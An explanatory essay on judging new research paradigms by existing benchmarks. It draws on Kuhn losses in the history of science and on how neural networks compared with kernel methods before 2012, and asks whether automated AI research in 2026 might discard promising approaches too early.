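# Judging new research paradigms by old benchmarks, and whether automated research would discard them too early

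## Paradigms, benchmarks and automated research

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs get better at a task by learning from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers mostly compare methods by ranking their scores on shared tests. This has generally served the field well, but the scores have not always predicted which methods would eventually do best. In the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks, the technology behind nearly all of today's best-known AI systems, trailed other methods on some standard tests. They overtook those methods in the 2010s and have since displaced them across most of the field.

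Around 2005, someone could have used benchmark scores to make a respectable case for giving up on neural networks. It is hard to say what, if anything, should have warned them against it. Similarly, some new theories in physics and chemistry at first explained fewer of the known facts than the theories they later replaced. These cases raise the question of how much a low score should count against an approach that few people have worked on yet. The question matters more now because AI companies are handing a growing share of their research to AI systems, and a system that picks ideas by their scores could repeat the same mistake far faster than people did.

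### Two ways of learning from examples

Kernel methods are the most important rivals in the history of neural networks. Both turn examples into a rule for making predictions. Given a few thousand photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", either can produce a rule that labels a new photograph.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers and full of adjustable numbers called weights, and it learns by making a prediction for each example, measuring the error and nudging every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. A kernel method starts from a formula, the kernel, that scores how similar any two examples are, and it learns by working out how heavily each training example should count when a new case comes along. In symbols, the kernel method's output for a new case x is a weighted sum:

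f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + α₂k(x₂, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x) + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, k is the kernel, and training determines the numbers α₁ to αₙ and the constant b. The support vector machine, the best-known kernel method, outputs "cat" if f(x) is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

In practice, a researcher using a kernel method usually decides in advance what counts as similar by choosing k, whereas a neural network with several layers learns during training which features of the photograph matter.

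### Paradigms and normal science

The current use of the word "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used the word in a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a research community shares, including its theories, instruments, techniques, values and metaphysics. In the narrow sense, it is a piece of past work that the community treats as a model of how to do science, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions or Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. Researchers draw on such a model to find new puzzles and ways of approaching them, and use it as the standard for judging proposed solutions.

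On Kuhn's account, most research is "normal science", which he likened to puzzle-solving. Like someone doing a crossword, a scientist in a settled field assumes that the problem has an answer, that the usual methods will find it, and that failure reflects on the solver rather than the problem. Scientists don't usually test the theory that guides them, and they ignore or explain away results that don't fit it if they can. They lose confidence in the theory and start looking for a replacement only when especially troublesome misfits accumulate. Kuhn thought this conservatism was useful because a field that constantly reopened its fundamentals would get little done.

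He also thought that no rule settles which paradigm to prefer. A replacement has to solve most of the problems that brought on the crisis and keep much, though not necessarily all, of its predecessor's problem-solving power. Scientists have no agreed way of weighing one solved puzzle against another, so rational people can disagree while the paradigms are still competing.

Applying this to machine learning takes one adjustment. A machine-learning paradigm is a family of methods, together with its tools and habits of evaluation, rather than a theory of nature. A historian of chemistry asks what a paradigm can explain, but in machine learning the question is mostly what it can do and how well. For example, the oxygen theory of combustion is a claim about what happens when wood burns, and it could be false, whereas kernel methods aren't claims about cats or dogs and can only be better or worse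 at telling the two apart.

This makes comparison easier in one respect. Kuhn held that rival paradigms lack a common measure, but a neural network and a support vector machine can be scored on the same test. In such comparisons, the *incumbent* is the paradigm that most of the field uses and improves, and a *newcomer* is a rival that has had much less development.

### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed task, with a fixed dataset and scoring rule, on which researchers compare methods. An organiser collects examples with known answers and splits them into a training set and a test set. Researchers may use the training set however they like, but the test set is kept out of training so that a method can't succeed by memorising the answers. Each method then gets one score, such as the percentage of test photographs it labels correctly, and a public table ranks the methods by score.

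The best-known case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was central to image recognition in the 2010s. According to an essay on the science of benchmarks from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, ImageNet supported real improvements for nearly a decade, under heavy competitive pressure. CIFAR-10 is a much smaller dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and more than 15,000 papers report results on it. Researchers often tried a new network design on CIFAR-10 first and tested it on ImageNet only if it did well. This is a small version of the selection process discussed here, because results on a test that takes little compute determine which ideas are tried on one that takes much more.

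The essay's author accepts most of the standard complaints about benchmarks, including that they narrow research and invite gaming. Statisticians recommend keeping the test set locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on them for years. Models' scores did not carry over from one dataset to another, but their ranking largely did, even though years of competing on public test sets should have made the results worthless. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

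That is good evidence that a benchmark ranking can reflect more than the quirks of one dataset. But the models were the field's leading designs, which had all had plenty of attention. A ranking compares methods as they stand on the day of the test, without accounting for how many people have worked on each or for how long.

Benchmark tables have become harder to interpret with today's language models. The models train on so much text from the web that outsiders often can't tell how much of the test material was in the training data. Many benchmarks now also combine dozens of tasks into a single ranking, and in some popular ones, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models.

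Benchmarks play much the same role in machine learning as model solutions do in Kuhn's account of science. Researchers use them as a source of problems and as a standard for judging answers. "Normal science" in this field often means improving scores on existing benchmarks.

### Automated research in late 2026

Automated research here means AI systems that propose, run and judge experiments with little human direction. In the simplest version, the system repeatedly proposes a change to a model or its training code, runs the changed version and scores the result. If the score beats the best so far, the system keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it drops the change and tries another. The system doesn't need to understand why a change helped, as long as it has scores to compare.

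OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a chain of work in which researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the successful ideas to the company's main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, divides such tasks into engineering and science. Engineering includes writing the code for an experiment and fixing it when it crashes. Science includes coming up with hypotheses, interpreting odd results and choosing among research ideas. At the time of the workshop, AI systems seemed to help most with engineering.

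Since then the companies' own figures have risen steeply. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also uses agents, which are AI systems that work through a task by themselves, writing code and running programs. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June the ratio had been below one.

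OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and running time does not measure results. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the agents.

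Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a different kind of measure in the same month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that the company used Slack messages and other internal records to grade its AI research and development work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at this level for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work reached AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

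A partly independent check followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, mainly to researchers using it as an assistant.

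The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. The underlying measure of progress also combines benchmark scores, mostly on tasks with clear answers, so it would reflect faster progress within the current paradigm much more readily than early progress on a new one.

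Days later, Anthropic went further and declared in a stock-market filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of improvement (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The declaration rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current models.

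Whether automated research would discard ideas too early depends less on how much of the work AI does than on who decides what to keep. OpenAI says that its people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce, but this is weak evidence, because a decision to drop a line of research can take a single sentence. There is also pressure to delegate such decisions. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that human attention now limited what agents could produce, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. Research that meets the strict definition above, with AI systems also doing the judging, is so far a small part of what these companies do, and the worry is mainly about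 where they are heading.

### The pruning argument

That worry has a definite structure. Call it the pruning argument, after the gardener who cuts back the weak shoots early. It has four premises:

1. Some approaches that will later do better than the incumbent first score below it.
2. The size of the gap does not reliably show which approaches those are.
3. Automated research keeps and drops approaches by their scores on existing benchmarks, and does so sooner than newcomers mature.
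4. Nobody develops the dropped approaches elsewhere or later.

If all four hold, automated research guided by existing benchmarks would discard promising new paradigms before they mature.

A made-up example shows how the premises fit together. Suppose the incumbent scores 90 on a benchmark, and two newcomers each score 82 after a week's work. With another year of development, the first newcomer would reach 94 and the second would stall at 85. The first is the kind of case that premise 1 describes. Nobody can identify it in the first week because both newcomers have the same score, as premise 2 describes. Under premise 3, the automated system drops both. If another laboratory then took up the first newcomer, or the same system returned to it five years later, its development would only be delayed. Under premise 4, neither happens, so it is lost.

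The first two premises concern how new approaches develop, and they would be just as true or false if people did all the selecting. Premise 3 introduces automation and makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. A system might judge by benchmark scores but give each new approach a long trial, or it might drop approaches early based on something other than their scores. Premise 4 is about everyone else, including universities, rival companies and researchers who haven't started yet.

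All four are also matters of degree. "Some approaches" might mean one in five or one in a thousand, and a gap can be a poor guide but still be of some use. The argument also doesn't imply that automated research would slow the field down overall. A system could discard several good new approaches and still improve the existing one enough to keep the field ahead of where it would otherwise be for years.

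## What a new paradigm can fail to explain that the old one did

When a new paradigm takes over, some problems that researchers had regarded as solved can become unsolved again. Philosophers of science call such a problem a Kuhn loss. Suppose that O is the set of problems the old paradigm solves and N is the set the new one solves. Then:

Kuhn losses = O \ N (the problems in O that are not in N)

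gains = N \ O (the problems in N that are not in O)

If the old paradigm solves problems 1 to 10 and the new one solves problems 4 to 20, a field that switches loses three solutions and gains ten.

N grows as people work on the new paradigm, so the list of losses depends on the date. The chemistry of burning provides one short-lived loss and one long one. For much of the eighteenth century, most chemists thought that a burning substance gave off a material called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier argued that it combined with oxygen from the air instead. At first, the burning of hydrogen was a strong argument against him, as Kuhn points out in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Further work removed this difficulty when chemists found that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, so the loss was due to the theory's immaturity. But Lavoisier's theory also didn't explain why metals resemble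 one another, which the phlogiston theory had, and another century of work on it didn't supply an explanation. So a paradigm can be mature, and better on the whole than its predecessor, and still fail to explain something its predecessor did.

Kuhn thought that new paradigms very commonly fell short at first. He wrote that the sciences would have had very few major revolutions if hard-headed people had judged new paradigms from the start only by the problems they solved. This is close to the first premise of the pruning argument, that some eventual winners start out behind. But Kuhn relied on a handful of famous cases and didn't count how many new paradigms did badly at first and continued to do badly.

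A new paradigm can lose an old explanation in different ways. Sometimes everyone still wants an answer and the new paradigm doesn't have one. Sometimes its supporters decide that the question was a bad one and stop asking it. For example, physicists at first widely rejected James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light because it gave no account of the material that light waves were supposed to travel through. Decades later they had accepted the theory and given up trying to design such a material. A community can also change its standard of explanation and accept an answer that the old school would not have called an explanation. These losses often occur together, but when people have stopped asking a question, nobody notices that the answer is missing.

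### Why metals resemble one another

In phlogiston chemistry, every metal was a compound of phlogiston and an "earth". Each metal had its own earth, but all metals contained the same phlogiston, which gave them their common properties. This explained why metals are more alike than the ores they come from.

The theory had practical uses too. Heating a metal in air usually turns it into a powder, the calx, which chemists took to be the earth left behind when the phlogiston escaped. To get the metal back, they heated the calx with something rich in phlogiston, such as charcoal. Vihalemm (2000), in *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory*, credits Georg Ernst Stahl, the theory's founder, with an early version of the idea that oxidation is reversible.

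Lavoisier took the metals to be elements, which left them with no common ingredient to explain why they were alike, and nineteenth-century chemists largely stopped asking why. According to Kuhn, explaining the qualities of substances had been one of chemistry's recognised tasks, but for much of that century nobody held it against a theory if it failed to do so. The question and the expectation that a theory should answer it returned in the twentieth century with a later paradigm, quantum mechanics, which traces the shared properties of metals to electrons that move freely through them.

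Vihalemm denies that this was a loss between two scientific paradigms. He argues that "phlogiston" had two meanings. In older natural philosophy it was a "principle", the underlying cause of a quality such as inflammability. In Stahl's theory it was a term in a scheme of reversible reactions, which Lavoisier completed by making it quantitative. In Vihalemm's view, chemists gave up explanation by principles as part of the move from natural philosophy to science.

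This changes where the loss belongs but doesn't supply the missing answer. If Vihalemm is right, though, the case is a weaker guide to machine learning, where the rival paradigms developed side by side in the same field.

### Why the planets circle in one direction

All the planets go round the Sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. René Descartes explained this by supposing that a vortex of invisible fluid carried them round. Isaac Newton replaced the fluid with gravity, but gravity would equally allow a planet to go the other way. Gottfried Leibniz raised this objection, as Smeenk recounts in *Cosmology and Physical Astronomy in Newton's General Scholium*. Newton answered that God had arranged the planets that way. Leibniz had anticipated this answer in a letter of 1690, and thought it bad philosophy to appeal to God's decision when a physical cause was available. Newton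 didn't investigate whether gravity could have formed the solar system.

In this case the solution was lost, but scientists still took the question seriously. In 1734 the Paris Academy of Sciences offered a prize for explaining the inclination of the planets' orbits. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell records that it divided the prize between John Bernoulli, who used vortices, and his son Daniel, a Newtonian. Astronomers now explain the planets' common direction by their origin in a single rotating disc of gas and dust. That explanation relies on gravity, so Newton's successors eventually used his own theory to help replace the lost solution. Vortices also returned in Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's mid-twentieth-century theory of how the solar system formed, according to Physics Today.

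This loss came with a large gain, because Newton's theory could handle comets. Some comets travel in the opposite direction to the planets, and others cut across their plane. It is hard to see how they could move that way through a fluid strong enough to carry planets along, or how a separate vortex for each comet could cross the Sun's without wrecking it. The same vortex that explained the planets' shared direction therefore made comets nearly inexplicable. Newton treated comets as subject to the same force as planets, and by 1705 Edmond Halley had used Newton's methods to calculate orbits from 24 sets of observations. Losing a false explanation does little harm, but people often can't tell at the time that it is false.

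Newton's followers also dropped a standard, the Cartesian rule that one body can move another only by touching it. Gravity broke this rule, and Kuhn relates that many people rejected Newton's theory for this reason, while others spent years looking for a mechanical cause. By the middle of the eighteenth century, almost everyone had stopped looking and accepted attraction as a basic property of matter. Einstein explained gravity in the twentieth century, so it had been reasonable to ask what causes it.

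### How a gas responds to an electric field

Physicists lost another explanation in 1921 and got it back five years later. It concerned electric susceptibility, which measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field. A molecule of hydrogen chloride has a positive end and a negative end. A field tends to line such molecules up, while their heat motion keeps knocking them out of line. For a gas with N molecules per unit of volume at temperature T, the susceptibility χ is

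χ = N(α + Cμ²/kT)

This is the Langevin–Debye formula. Here α accounts for how the field distorts each molecule, μ is the molecule's dipole moment (a measure of how much charge is separated, and how far), k is a constant of nature and C is a plain number. In classical physics, averaging over all the directions a molecule can point gives C = 1/3. This value barely depends on how one models the molecule.

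The old quantum theory, which physicists used for atoms until 1925, allowed a molecule only certain motions. This changed the average and made it depend heavily on the details of the model. In 1928 the physicist John Van Vleck, who later supervised Kuhn's doctorate, set out the history in a table, which Midwinter and Janssen (2012) reproduce in *Kuhn Losses Regained*.

| Theory | C | Dipole moment of hydrogen chloride (10⁻¹⁸ electrostatic units) |
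|---|---|---|
| Classical, 1912 | 1/3 | 1.034 |
| Old quantum theory with whole quanta, 1921 | 1.54 | 0.481 |
| Old quantum theory with half quanta, 1925 | 4.57 | 0.332 |
| Quantum mechanics, 1926 | 1/3 | 1.034 |

The right-hand column shows the dipole moment physicists would infer from measurements of the gas if they trusted each value of C. By 1925 the inferred moment had fallen to about a third of its original value, and in 1926 it returned to the original value.

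Hardly anyone worried about this at the time. Wolfgang Pauli, who calculated the 1.54, remarked only that the number now depended on the model, and suggested an experiment to decide between his formula and the classical one. C. T. Zahn tried this in 1924 and found that the data couldn't settle the question. Reliable measurements in favour of 1/3 seem to have arrived only after quantum mechanics had restored that value. Most physicists in the field were interested in spectra, the patterns of light that atoms emit and absorb, where the old quantum theory was doing well.

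The same theory had a second loss, which experiments did reveal. Normally, a material bends light more strongly as the light's frequency rises, but near certain frequencies this reverses. Classical physics predicted the reversals at the frequencies the material absorbs, and experiments confirmed this, but the old quantum theory predicted them at other frequencies. Niels Bohr and others objected early on, and Hendrik Kramers solved the problem in 1924.

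If physicists in 1921 had scored theories against measurements, the scores would have revealed the error about the bending of light but not the error in C, because they had no measurement good enough to test C. The warning signs were theoretical. C had been the same for almost any model but now changed with each one, and it differed from the classical value even at high temperatures, where physicists expected quantum and classical results to agree.

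### How much should a loss count?

The philosopher of science Heinz Post held that successors keep what worked in the theories they replace. The move from classical physics to quantum mechanics supports him, since the value of 1/3 survived. The old quantum theory doesn't, unless it was too short-lived to count as a successor. The other two cases fit only if the lost explanations never really worked, which is defensible because neither phlogiston nor a whirlpool round the Sun exists. But if an explanation counts as having worked only when it survives, Post's claim can hardly be wrong, and it would not have helped a chemist choose between theories in 1785.

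Kuhn's position was closer to this than it might seem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a new theory must keep nearly all of its predecessor's ability to solve quantitative problems but could lose some of its qualitative explanations. Metals and planets fit this pattern. The constant C is harder to classify because it is a number, but one that nobody had been able to check.

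Larry Laudan dropped the demand that successors keep everything. He also attacked one reason for expecting them to. If theories succeed because they are roughly true, later theories should preserve much of what they contain, but in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* he argued that the history of science refutes several versions of this view. On his account, a field can make progress while losing solutions, as long as it solves more of the problems that matter. One way to write this down is to give each problem p a weight w(p), and to call the change progress if

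the sum of w(p) over the gains > the sum of w(p) over the losses

In the example with 20 problems, the new paradigm gained ten and lost three. If each gain is worth 1 and each loss is worth 5, the losses outweigh the gains by 15 to 10, although a simple count favours the new paradigm.

It is hard to agree on how much weight each problem deserves. Newton's supporters cared a great deal about predicting orbits, but many Cartesians did not. Smeenk notes that the philosopher Nicolas Malebranche kept publishing new editions of his own vortex theory without revising them to answer Newton. Patton, in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, discusses Kuhn's general reason for expecting such disputes. Counting solved problems can't settle them because the two sides never entirely share the same list of problems and the same standards for a solution. She also points out that Kuhn later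 limited the mismatch between paradigms to a handful of terms, which leaves more common ground for comparing them than his early work suggested.

Chang argues in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that historians and philosophers usually list what the phlogiston theory got wrong but seldom do the same for Lavoisier's theory. Lavoisier believed oxygen makes acids acidic, but nobody could extract oxygen from muriatic acid (now called hydrochloric acid). He thought the heat of a fire came from oxygen gas as it combined with the fuel, but gunpowder burns without oxygen gas. Henry Cavendish, one of the best experimenters of the time, judged in 1784 that phlogiston explained all the phenomena at least as well as Lavoisier's theory did. Some chemists later used both theories, explaining weights with oxygen and what chemists now treat as questions of energy with phlogiston.

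Some of these were mistakes by Lavoisier rather than Kuhn losses, but they make it much less obvious that his theory was ahead when chemists began to adopt it. Chang finds it hard to tell which theory fitted the evidence better, because there is no agreed way to combine so many different phenomena into one figure.

Machine-learning researchers can weigh a new paradigm's gains against its losses using a benchmark score, which often gives every test example the same weight. The score settles a great deal, but only about the problems on the test.

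### What machine learning gave up with kernel methods

Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, displaced kernel methods. In making the switch, researchers gave up a training procedure with a single best answer, a type of mathematical guarantee and, for a time, some performance on small datasets.

Training a support vector machine means finding the function f that makes this quantity as small as possible:

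λ‖f‖² + (1/n) × the sum over all n examples of max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ))

Here yᵢ is +1 if photograph xᵢ shows a cat and −1 if it shows a dog. The first part penalises complicated functions, the second penalises examples that f gets wrong or only just gets right, and λ sets the balance between them. The whole quantity is shaped like a single bowl, so a procedure that keeps going downhill will approach the bottom. Two laboratories with the same data and settings should therefore end up with practically the same classifier.

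The training loss of a neural network usually has many local minima. Which one training reaches depends partly on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. In practice, most of the minima it reaches are good enough, and few people who train large networks now ask for proof that they have found the best one. They have dropped that standard, much as Newton's followers stopped asking for a mechanical cause of gravity.

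The guarantee concerns the margin, γ, which is the width of the gap a classifier leaves between its boundary and the training examples. Leaving out constant factors and a small allowance for an unlucky sample, the theorem is that, with high probability,

error rate on new cases ≤ share of training examples inside the margin or on the wrong side + R/(γ√n)

R measures how far the examples spread out. The bound shrinks as the margin widens and as the number of examples grows, and it doesn't depend on how many features the kernel uses. This helps explain why a support vector machine can use an enormous number of features without simply memorising its training data.

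The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the training examples, and the figure it gives is often too high to be a useful forecast. It was mainly valuable as an explanation. Theorists have proved similar bounds for deep networks, but the bounds for large networks are usually too loose to explain how well those networks perform.

Strength on small datasets is different because a test can measure it. Prediction from tables shows what can happen to this kind of advantage. Each row might be a patient and each column a fact such as age or blood pressure. The task is to predict another column, such as whether the patient will be back in hospital within a month. The method to beat was the tree ensemble rather than the kernel method. A decision tree sorts the rows with a series of yes-or-no questions, and an ensemble combines the answers of many trees.

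In 2022, a decade after deep networks took over image recognition, tree ensembles still generally outperformed them on medium-sized tables. In 2025, a neural network called TabPFN overtook tree ensembles on small tables. Its developers had trained it beforehand on millions of artificial tables, so it doesn't have to learn each new table from scratch. It takes in the rows with known answers alongside the new rows and predicts the missing values directly. For small tables, at least, neural networks had trailed because the methods were immature, though someone looking at the 2022 scores might reasonably have concluded that neural networks were unsuited to tables.

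TabPFN didn't bring back the single optimum or the margin guarantee. Its scores would be the same if it had.

A benchmark measures lost performance but not lost explanation. It can underrate a new paradigm because it counts everything the paradigm can't do yet, including things that a few more years of work would fix. It can also overrate one, because a missing guarantee or explanation doesn't lower the score. The trees' lead in 2022 counted in full against neural networks, whereas Pauli's 1.54 would not have counted against the old quantum theory in 1921.

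## How neural networks compared with kernel methods before 2012

In the usual account, support vector machines beat neural networks on the benchmarks of the 1990s and 2000s, so most researchers switched to what proved to be the wrong method. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) give this account in *Position* and call the shift rational at the time but ultimately misleading.

The published scores are more mixed. Neural networks matched or beat kernel methods on handwritten digits for most of the period, but did much worse at recognising everyday objects from a few dozen examples of each. Results also depended on the type of network. A fully connected network treats an image as a list of pixel values in no particular order. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so a filter that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect the same edge anywhere.

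### Handwritten digits

MNIST, the standard digit benchmark, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single handwritten digits. In 1998 a group at AT&T's laboratories compared more than a dozen methods on it. Their convolutional network, LeNet-5, misread 0.95% of the test digits, and the best support vector machine trained on the same unaltered images misread 1.1%. Adding slightly shifted or distorted copies of the training digits improved both kinds of method.

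| Year and conditions | Best neural network (% wrong) | Best support vector machine (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, original images | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 1998, with altered copies | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2002–2003, with altered copies | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| 2006, no use of the image's layout | 1.25 | 1.4 |

The AT&T group put the uncertainty in its error rates at about 0.1 percentage points, so most of the 1998 results are close to ties. A support vector machine briefly held the record in 2002, with an error rate of 0.56%, and a convolutional network took it back the next year.

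The AT&T group had been developing convolutional networks since 1989, and in 1998 it described support vector machines as relatively new and likely to improve. Support vector machines already performed nearly as well, with no built-in knowledge that their input was an image. They would have done just as well if the pixels of every image had been shuffled in the same way, whereas a convolutional network depends on neighbouring pixels staying together.

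An early form of the support vector machine had beaten the group's first convolutional network, which prompted the group to look for a better one. They trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and then all 60,000 images, and concluded that more data would improve it further. They predicted that neural networks' advantage would grow as datasets did, and over the next 14 years it largely did.

The error rates also did not reflect how much computation each method needed. A standard support vector machine needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to read one digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5. A more efficient version needed 650,000 and had an error rate of 1.1%.

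Fully connected networks fit the usual story better. On the unaltered images, the best one in the 1998 comparison got 2.95% of the digits wrong, more than twice the error rate of a good support vector machine. By 2005, other researchers had reduced this to about 1.5% on the same 60,000 images by starting with smaller weights, changing how the network measured its errors and training it more gently. So about half of the 1998 error came from immature training methods, and researchers removed it without more data or a new kind of network.

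In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh presented another way to train a network with several layers. Until then, most researchers had found such networks impractical to train unless they were convolutional. The new method trained one layer at a time to model the images, and then adjusted all the layers together. Without using the layout of the pixels, the deep belief network misclassified 1.25% of MNIST images, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine and 1.51% for the best ordinary network.

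This paper helped revive interest in deep networks, but its network beat the support vector machine by only 15 digits out of 10,000, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When Hinton and colleagues trained the network for another six weeks, its error rate varied between 1.12% and 1.31%. Anyone who took up deep networks because of this result did so because the training method seemed promising, since the lead was too small to justify it.

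### Harder digits and simple shapes

By 2007, many methods did well on MNIST, so it was a poor test of what deep networks might add. Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) introduced harder tests in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors*. Some had digits on backgrounds of random noise or pieces of photographs. Others involved telling tall rectangles from wide ones, or deciding whether a white shape was convex (without dents or holes).

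The table gives error rates for six of these tests, each scored on 50,000 images. The ordinary network had one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and the deep belief network had three.

| Test | Training images | Support vector machine (% wrong) | Ordinary network (% wrong) | Deep belief network (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 10,000 | 3.03 | 4.69 | 3.11 |
| Digits on random noise | 10,000 | 14.58 | 20.04 | 6.73 |
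| Digits on photographs | 10,000 | 22.61 | 27.41 | 16.31 |
| Rectangle outlines | 1,000 | 2.15 | 7.16 | 2.60 |
| Rectangles filled with photographs | 10,000 | 24.04 | 33.20 | 22.50 |
| Convex shapes | 6,000 | 19.13 | 32.25 | 18.63 |

The support vector machine beat the ordinary neural network on all six tests. Against the deep belief network, a neural network built and trained differently, it was ahead on rectangle outlines, about level on plain digits and convex shapes, and behind on the other three. On noisy backgrounds it made more than twice as many errors as the deep belief network. Someone who had tried only the ordinary network would have concluded that neural networks were well behind, even though the deep belief network was already ahead on half of the tests.

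The comparison was biased in both directions. Larochelle and colleagues searched thoroughly for the support vector machine's best settings, but could try only 50 to 150 combinations for each deep network because a single network could take more than a day to train. They also retrained the support vector machine on the images set aside for choosing its settings. But they designed the tests themselves, to have the kind of complexity they hoped deep networks would handle well.

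They also reported that the deep networks' advantage shrank as neighbouring background pixels became more alike, as they are in real photographs. The researchers then tried their most realistic dataset, NORB, which contains photographs of toys under varying light and against cluttered backgrounds. The full-size images needed networks too large for the computer's memory, so they halved the width and height of the images. The deep belief network got 51.6% wrong, against 43.6% for the support vector machine and 43.2% for the ordinary network.

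### Thirty pictures per category

Caltech-101 was a popular test of object recognition in the 2000s. It contains photographs of 101 kinds of object, such as lobsters and Windsor chairs. Researchers usually trained on 30 photographs of each, or about 3,000 in all. MNIST, by comparison, has about 6,000 training images for each digit.

In 2006 a kernel method called spatial pyramid matching labelled 64.6% of the test pictures correctly. It used SIFT, a hand-designed summary of the edges in a small patch of an image, rather than learning from raw pixels. It sorted the patches into 200 types, divided the picture into quarters and those quarters into quarters, and counted the patches of each type in each region. It treated two pictures as similar if their counts matched, and a support vector machine used this similarity to choose a label. Without the division into regions, the method got 41.2%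 right.

Networks had to learn from the 3,000 pictures the kind of features that SIFT's designers had built by hand. In 2007 Ranzato, Huang and colleagues trained filters on unlabelled images and then trained a classifier on the filters' output. Their system came close to the record on MNIST, with an error rate of 0.64%, but on Caltech-101 it got 54% right, about ten points behind the spatial pyramid.

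In his 2009 talk *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, LeCun, one of the developers of LeNet-5, said that convolutional networks trained only on labelled examples didn't work on datasets such as Caltech-101 because they had too few labels.

A shortage of labels was only part of the problem. In the same year, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and Ranzato tested different versions of a small convolutional network on Caltech-101. A conventional version got 29.7% right. Adding rectification, which in their network meant ignoring the minus signs on the filters' outputs, raised the score to 59.5%. Evening out the contrast within each small area raised it to 64.7%. With both steps, even a network whose filters kept their random starting weights got almost 63%. The score more than doubled on the same 3,000 pictures, so the immaturity of the network design explained much of the original gap.

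This brought networks level with the kernel method of 2006, but competing methods had improved by then. According to the project page of LeCun's group at NYU, a system built on SIFT later passed 75%, which put the hand-designed approach well ahead again.

Caltech-101 was an imperfect test of object recognition for any method. Most objects were centered in the picture with little clutter around them. In some categories, rotating the images had also left marks in the corners that a program could use as clues. The spatial pyramid classified 97.6% of minarets correctly, partly because of these corners, but only 27.5% of beavers. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto use the dataset to teach the pitfalls of dataset design.

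### The 2012 ImageNet result

The ImageNet contest supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. In 2012, AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined classifiers trained on hand-designed features, had 26.2%, and the previous year's winner had 25.8%. AlexNet's figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of ImageNet photographs. The five trained only on the contest's images reached 16.4%, so the extra data accounts for little of the lead.

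Contestants in the 2012 ImageNet competition had around 1,200 labelled photographs per category, compared with 30 in the usual Caltech-101 test. The runner-up had the same photographs as AlexNet, so AlexNet won because it made better use of the data, not just because there was more of it.

AlexNet's developers could also train a far larger network, with about 60 million weights, roughly a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, which were made for video games and do many simple calculations at once. LeNet-5 had taken two or three days to train on a single processor, using much smaller images.

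Training techniques had improved too. AlexNet set negative values to zero, a form of rectification that made training several times faster. Its developers added shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs to the training data. They also used *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. AlexNet succeeded without the layer-by-layer training used in 2006, which had helped bring deep networks back.

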